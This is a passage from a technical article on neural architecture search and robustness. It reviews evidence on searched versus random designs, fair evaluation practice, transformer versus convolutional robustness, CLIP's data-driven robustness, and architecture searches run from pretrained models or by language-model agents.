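| 0.5 | 3.28 | 3.37 |
| 1.0 | 4.61 | 3.12 |
| 2.0 | 7.45 | 2.33 |

Someone who chose the strength by the supernet's error would pick 0.5, but the setting with the worst supernet produced the best final network.

Searching over designs and training settings together avoids choosing a design under the wrong settings, but it increases selection noise. Trying nine combinations of settings for each of 300 designs gives 2,700 candidates. If all were equally good, the top scorer would score 3.5 standard deviations above its true performance, compared with 2.9 for 300 candidates. It makes sense to include only the settings most likely to change how the designs rank, such as the learning rate or the strength of adversarial training.

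### How much do searches improve on random designs?

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran eight searches, drew eight random designs from the same search space, and trained all 16 designs in the same way. They then computed

relative improvement = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

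In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched designs were worse on average than the random ones. The average differences ranged from −3.44% for ENAS to +2.87% for StacNAS, both on CIFAR-100. Only P-DARTS beat random designs on all five datasets.

Yang and colleagues used random sampling as their baseline, which is easy to beat. Random sampling returns a single random design, and Lindauer and Hutter (2019) distinguish it from random search in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*. A method that failed Yang and colleagues' test therefore did no better than choosing a design without looking at any scores.

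The gains are small partly because the search spaces contain few bad designs. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the best design was only half a point above average. Replacing the usual operations with a deliberately worse set lowered accuracy by just 0.18 points.

Chance explains part of even this small spread. Retraining 32 designs with a second seed changed their accuracy by 0.13 points on average, and the two rankings had a τ of 0.48. If the errors are normally distributed, chance accounts for about a quarter of the variation between designs. Changing the number of cells also changed the ranking (τ = 0.54), and some designs moved by up to 18 of 32 places. DARTS searches with 8 cells and builds its final CIFAR-10 network with 20, so this reordering directly affects its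 results.

Training made a much bigger difference than search. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs with ten recipes, ranging from basic training to a recipe with longer training, more channels and stronger image augmentation. The best recipe added over three points, while the best search had gained only 0.69 points over random designs on CIFAR-10. Some of the recipe's gain is architectural in the broad sense, since more channels make a network larger, but it didn't come from a search.

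These results concern clean accuracy. Devaguptapu and colleagues tested four random DARTS cells under PGD and found a standard deviation of 4.7 points, which suggests that robust accuracy can vary more within the same space. A search for robustness may therefore have more to gain, but also more noise.

Later comparisons with random designs have had mixed results. *Rethink DARTS Search Space and Renovate a New Benchmark* (2023) built a harder space, in which the three best methods beat random sampling by 1.3 points on average. Earlier studies had mostly found a gap of less than 0.5 points in the usual space. *NAS-FAS* (2020) searched for networks that detect fake faces, such as printed photographs, and beat random sampling in all four of its search spaces. In 2026, Jeong and colleagues used one training recipe to compare search methods within the spaces that their language model had designed.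 Evolutionary search found the best design on three tasks, and random search did on three others.

### What a fair test requires

Lindauer and Hutter list 14 practices for NAS researchers, including publishing their code, testing each component separately and reporting how they tuned the search itself. Researchers use the list; *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025), for example, includes a completed checklist that confirms a comparison with random search and multiple runs. But none of the 14 practices mentions distribution shifts or adversarial attacks, so robustness tests need additional rules.

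Every method should get the same total computation. If a method runs four searches of one GPU-day each and spends half a GPU-day checking each result, its search took six GPU-days, not one. For a robust search, the total should also include the attacks and any tuning of the penalty. When Zhang and Zhao audited Orcetra, they found that it had used a median of 120 seconds under a nominal limit of 60 and had chosen its models on the test data. On the datasets they ran again with both faults corrected, its share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Choosing on the test data accounted for 4.8 points of the fall, and unequal computation for most of the rest.

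A random-search baseline should use the same search space, objective and budget as the new method. A search for clean accuracy is a useful second baseline because it shows what the robustness objective adds. All the chosen designs should then be trained with the same recipe. That recipe may favour one design, so a second comparison could tune the recipe separately for each design, with equal budgets.

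Researchers need to repeat the whole search, not only the final training. If the robust accuracy of the returned network has a standard deviation of two points from one search to the next, a comparison would need about 16 searches per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point advantage at the usual 5% significance level. *LESS* (2026), a fast supernet search, meets this standard on NAS-Bench-201, with 16 independently seeded searches followed by a replication with eight new seeds. Benchmarks of trained networks let random and evolutionary searches look up each result, so repeating them takes little compute, but methods like DARTS still have to train a supernet every time.

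Finally, the test should use a shift or attack that played no part in the search. Researchers should not have used it to score candidates, set a weight such as FlatNAS's λ, or choose which version of the method to publish. It should also differ in kind from anything the search used, since a search that used one kind of blur has partly prepared the network for another. If the search used PGD, the finished network could be tested with Square and with an attack designed for that network. Once researchers have used the results to improve their method, the next version needs a new test. Even an unused test set gives noisy estimates if it is small. When Hu and Tang measured improvement on 64 unused questions, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about six points.

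## How much does architecture add in large pretrained models?

Most of the networks in these experiments are small image classifiers trained from scratch. People who build a system today usually start from a model pretrained on a huge amount of data, and pretraining can matter far more than architecture search, as it did in the NAS-OoD experiments on PACS. Architecture could still add something if some designs make better use of the same data.

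### Transformers and convolutional networks

In 2021, two teams concluded that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. Shao and colleagues found this under adversarial attack, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues on shifted images after large-scale pretraining. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021; not the NAS-OoD team) objected that these comparisons were unfair. The comparisons often set ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, against a transformer with about 86 million, and the networks also differed in training length, data and image augmentation.

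Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone, and the two models reached almost the same clean accuracy. After adversarial training, DeiT-S had 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, compared with 26.4% for ResNet-50.

They then changed ResNet-50's activation function, a function the network applies to each number between layers. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. The transformer uses GELU, which has a similar shape, but its slope changes smoothly. With GELU, ResNet-50 also scored 35.5%.

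Bai and colleagues count this as borrowing from the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the network. The result shows that a convolutional network can match a transformer under attack, but it does not show that architecture is unimportant. Changing this one operation added nine points of robust accuracy and slightly raised clean accuracy, and a search could easily include that choice.

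Results from an attack that covers parts of the image with textured patches are better evidence that training affects robustness. ResNet-50 scored 19.7% and DeiT-S scored 47.7%, but only DeiT-S had trained on strongly altered images. After training with two of the same kinds of alteration, ResNet-50 scored 52.4%.

The transformer kept some of its lead on shifted images. The table includes the best ResNet-50 recipe that Bai and colleagues found. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are hard to classify, and Stylized-ImageNet contains pictures with their original textures removed.

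| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | Common corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 8.3% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe | 75.7% | 6.3% | 10.8% | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 13.0% | 48.0 |

The better recipe closes about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on the other two tests, so training had a larger effect than the "subtle" one that Bai and colleagues describe. ImageNet-A exaggerates the remaining gap because it consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

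Their strongest evidence that architecture matters comes from training each network on the other's outputs. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S taught by a ResNet-50 scored 10.9%. Both students scored closer to the usual level for their own architecture than to their teacher's level.

DeiT-S had a smaller lead when Bai and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and compared it with ResNet-101, a convolutional network twice its size with similar clean accuracy. DeiT-S led by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. These networks were trained only on ImageNet, which is far smaller than the datasets used to train current models.

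### Where CLIP's robustness came from

OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021 and trained it to match 400 million images with their captions. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set, but CLIP lost only about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

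They measured effective robustness:

effective robustness = OoD accuracy − OoD accuracy expected from ID accuracy

The expected value comes from a line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models, like those Miller and colleagues found. If models with 70% accuracy on ImageNet usually score 40% on sketches, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy that scores 50% on sketches has an effective robustness of 10 points.

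Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the loss function. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained the same type of network on these photographs twice, once with captions and once with class labels. Both versions fell roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet models, so the captions had not made the network more robust.

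The second experiment kept CLIP-style images but dropped most of the language. Fang and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on about 15 million Flickr photographs without their text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted images. A CLIP model with the same architecture, trained on the photographs with all their captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

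Changing the prompts or the loss function made little difference to robustness. Earlier work, including that of Miller and colleagues, had ruled out the number of images as the explanation. Fang and colleagues therefore conclude that a more diverse training distribution is the main cause.

Fang and colleagues left architecture out of the five explanations because Radford and colleagues, who created CLIP, had found that architecture and size did not affect its robustness. But effective robustness excludes any gain that comes with higher in-distribution accuracy. A design that raised accuracy on ordinary and shifted images together would give users more correct answers but have an effective robustness of zero.

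### Architecture and pretraining in 2026

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) compares both influences in networks that drive a car from camera images. The networks were trained on 14 recordings from one setting, a rural road on a dry summer day, and tested on how often they drove successfully in other conditions.

| Driving network | Success in other conditions |
|---|---|
| Convolutional | 40.4% |
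| Transformer | 57.2% |
| Transformer with DINO features | 84.0% |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.4% |
| Transformer with BLIP2 features | 88.5% |

DINO, CLIP and BLIP2 are large pretrained models that turn each image into features for the driving network. Switching from the convolutional network to a transformer added about 17 points, and using pretrained features added another 27 to 31. Architecture mattered a lot here, but pretraining mattered more. Part of the gain from pretraining may come from the pretrained models' own architectures. Only the transformer was combined with pretrained features, so the experiment does not show whether it would still outperform the convolutional network if both used them.

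Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, asked whether a pretrained model's weights reveal how much accuracy it will lose under shift. They collected 116 models for text, images, proteins and other data, and computed statistics that describe how evenly each weight matrix spreads its effect over different directions. They then looked for the statistic that best matched the loss of accuracy within each group of models:

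| How they grouped the models | Average strength of the correlation |
|---|---|
| All together | 0.245 |
| By pretraining method | 0.478 |
| By architecture | 0.745 |
| By both | 0.824 |

This suggests that the meaning of a weight statistic depends on both architecture and pretraining, but it does not show how much either contributes to a model's robustness.

Part of the rise in the table is probably due to chance, because high correlations arise by chance more often in smaller groups. Four of the 15 smallest groups contain only five models. With five models, an unrelated statistic has a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, about 13% of the time, and the best of seven unrelated statistics reaches 0.8 about 63% of the time. Bae and colleagues reduced this risk by using theory to narrow the choice of statistic. They also recorded their predictions for three new families of models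 before testing them, and got the direction right each time.

They report that acting on these statistics narrowed the gap between ID and OoD accuracy by 24% while retaining 87.5% of ID performance. The gap can narrow even when both accuracies fall. For example, with these changes, a model that started with 80% ID and 60% OoD accuracy would end with 70% and 54.8%.

### Searching from a pretrained model

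Nobody can train thousands of large language models from scratch to compare their designs. A search can instead start from one trained model and change parts of it.

Current searches often target attention. In a standard language model, full attention compares each token (a word or part of a word) with all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The model also stores data about every earlier token in a cache. Linear attention replaces the cache with a fixed-size summary, which is much faster on long texts but can lose details the model needs later.

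Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, combine the two with a method called PostNAS. It starts from a pretrained model such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, freezes the MLP in each layer, and searches over the attention parts in four steps:

1. Put a linear-attention alternative beside every full-attention layer, which makes the model a supernet. Train random combinations to reproduce the original model's features, then search for the layers where full attention matters most.
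2. Try several existing kinds of linear attention and keep the most accurate.
3. Add a convolution whose filter changes with the input.
4. Compare nine settings for the number and size of the attention heads, with the size of the cache held fixed.

If two of the 28 layers keep full attention, the first step has 378 possible placements. This step minimizes the loss on the correct answer for MMLU, a set of exam questions, and maximizes accuracy for mathematics and for retrieving facts from a text. The later steps trade off accuracy against speed.

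Jet-Nemotron-2B scored 39.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 37.8% for the similarly sized Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and it produced text 47 times as fast with long inputs. After the architecture search, the model was trained on another 350 billion tokens, with extra mathematics and code, so its higher score doesn't come from architecture alone.

The search used no measure of robustness, and the main results include no tests under adversarial attack or matched distribution shift and no calibration scores. The most closely related test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. Jet-Nemotron-2B scored 47.8%, between Qwen2.5-1.5B (46.6%) and Qwen3-1.7B-Base (48.8%), so there was no obvious loss of truthfulness.

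Gu and colleagues found that only two or three layers were crucial for retrieval, and that these were not necessarily the layers crucial for MMLU. A search that keeps the layers needed for its own tests may therefore replace a layer that matters for unusual wording or an unfamiliar subject, and the loss could go unnoticed. Checking for this would take little compute, because the trained supernet could run the same placements on a set of shifted questions.

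Two other model families from NVIDIA, the company behind Jet-Nemotron, also come from searches for efficiency. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) describes small language models that mix several kinds of layer, with searches for either low latency or high accuracy per parameter. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes the compression of a 120-billion-parameter model to 74 billion parameters. A small router with parameters ψ selects the parts to keep, while training minimises

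distillation loss(θ, ψ) + λ × budget loss(ψ)

Here θ stands for the smaller model's weights. The distillation loss measures how far the smaller model's outputs are from the original model's, and the budget loss penalises it for missing the target size. Neither term measures robustness, and Gambella and colleagues point out in their survey that making a model efficient does not by itself make it robust.

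Distillation may pass on some of the original model's robustness, but it compares the two models only on the training text, and their outputs may differ on other kinds of text. Adding shifted or adversarial text to the distillation data would penalise those differences, much as ProARD did with attacked images.

### Searches run by language-model agents

An agent that writes code does not need a fixed search space. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built ASI-Arch, in which language models propose changes to a linear-attention design called DeltaNet, write the code, train the result and interpret it. The system ran 1,773 experiments, using models of 20 million parameters, and scored candidates by

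fitness = ⅓ × [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + J]

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark scores. The function σ flattens large values so that neither term dominates. J is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance.

The search also guarded against designs that use the words they are supposed to predict. It discarded any candidate whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, and a later check changed the end of a text to confirm that the model still processed the beginning in the same way. These checks make the scores more trustworthy, but they don't measure robustness.

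Xu and colleagues trained about 150 of the candidates at 340 million parameters and five at 1.3 billion. The best one beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points on 14 tests. Eight of these tests had guided the search, and six had not:

| | Gain on the eight search tests (points) | Gain on the six new tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best design | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| Average of the five designs | 0.77 | 0.29 |

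Gains are smaller on the new tests, as expected after choosing among so many candidates. The new tests are different tasks rather than shifted versions of the same task, although Xu and colleagues call them out-of-distribution. A drop in score from one task to another is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a distribution shift.

One of the new tests, BBQ, measures social bias with multiple-choice questions. All five designs beat DeltaNet on it, but their scores of 30% to 31.5% are below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Without BBQ, the average gain on the new tests falls from 0.29 to 0.13 points.

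A follow-up, *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to training data and learning algorithms. It reports the same 0.97-point gain from architecture and a 3.96-point gain from better preparation of the pretraining data. The gains come from separate experiments, so their ratio isn't exact, and neither measures robustness. A searched architecture for predicting which drugs act on which proteins raised AUROC by 6.94 points in "cold-start" tests, which involve drugs or proteins absent from the training data. This is the clearest gain under distribution shift from any of these agent-run searches.

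Other agents have searched with similar objectives:

- *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) used 16 agents running GPT-6 Astra for 80 rounds. They designed models of about 150 million parameters, and the best design was then scaled up to 1.3 billion. Slower designs got fewer training tokens, which discouraged the agents from buying accuracy with extra computation. The tests covered language modelling, common sense and retrieval. One set of retrieval tasks played no part in the search.
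- *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) had an agent edit a model of molecules, train it for five minutes, and keep the change if the validation loss fell. One comparison used random architectures and another let the agent change only the training settings, so the experiment could separate architecture from tuning.
- Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave one agent about ten weeks to improve an unusual vision transformer. It ran about 100 experiments, changing one thing at a time and keeping the change only if the main score improved. A single early idea produced roughly 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10.

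None of these three objectives includes resistance to attack, accuracy under a distribution shift or calibration.

### Giving an agent a robustness objective

Adding a second score to these searches would require a new rule for which changes the agents keep. Under a rule that accepts only improvements in the main score, an agent would reject a change that lost 0.1 points of clean accuracy and gained 5 points of robust accuracy. Safdar and Saadeldin found that such a rule also pushes the agent towards small, safe changes, because it amounts to a local search.

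One alternative is to keep a set of Pareto-optimal designs and let the agent build on any of them. Another is to require a minimum accuracy on shifted data. Jeong and colleagues say their system can enforce limits such as a maximum number of parameters by stating them in the prompt and rejecting candidates that break them. A minimum accuracy could be enforced the same way.

The measure also has to work on small models. ASI-Arch tested each candidate on 500 questions per benchmark, and at 20 million parameters, DeltaNet answered only about 32% correctly. At that accuracy, a score on one benchmark has a standard error of about two percentage points. Harder, shifted questions would push small models closer to guessing and make their scores less informative. Loss on text from sources missing from the training data would be less noisy, because every token contributes to it.

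Measuring resistance to attack would take much more computation. A quick-to-compute proxy could rule out some architectures first, but the proxies tested so far were designed for image classifiers.

### A small effect or a free one?

There is a strong case for spending a research budget on data rather than architecture search. More diverse images explain most of CLIP's robustness, and pretrained features helped the driving networks more than a better architecture did. Architecture search also cannot supply information missing from the training data, such as the symptoms of a rare disease that the training text never mentions.

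The argument for improving architecture is that a better architecture can be combined with large-scale pretraining. Once one has been found, everyone who uses it benefits without collecting more data. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised accuracy under attack by nine points with hardly any extra computation. Even a one-point gain could be worthwhile for a model that answers millions of questions a day.

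However, a searched architecture can run more slowly than the one it replaces. ASI-Arch's five final designs processed input text at 52% to 59% of DeltaNet's speed and needed 1.4 to 2 times as much memory in the same tests. In the driving experiment, the transformer took about 2.4 times as long per decision as the convolutional network. A fair comparison would use a larger version of the old design that takes as long to run as the new one. By contrast, the last step of PostNAS improved accuracy with almost no change in speed.

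Searches that start from a pretrained model also make it practical to compare the effects of architecture and data directly. Researchers could derive several equally fast designs from one model, train each on several mixtures of data, and test them all under the same distribution shifts. With a few random seeds for each combination, they could measure how much robustness varies with the design and with the data, and whether the best design depends on the data.
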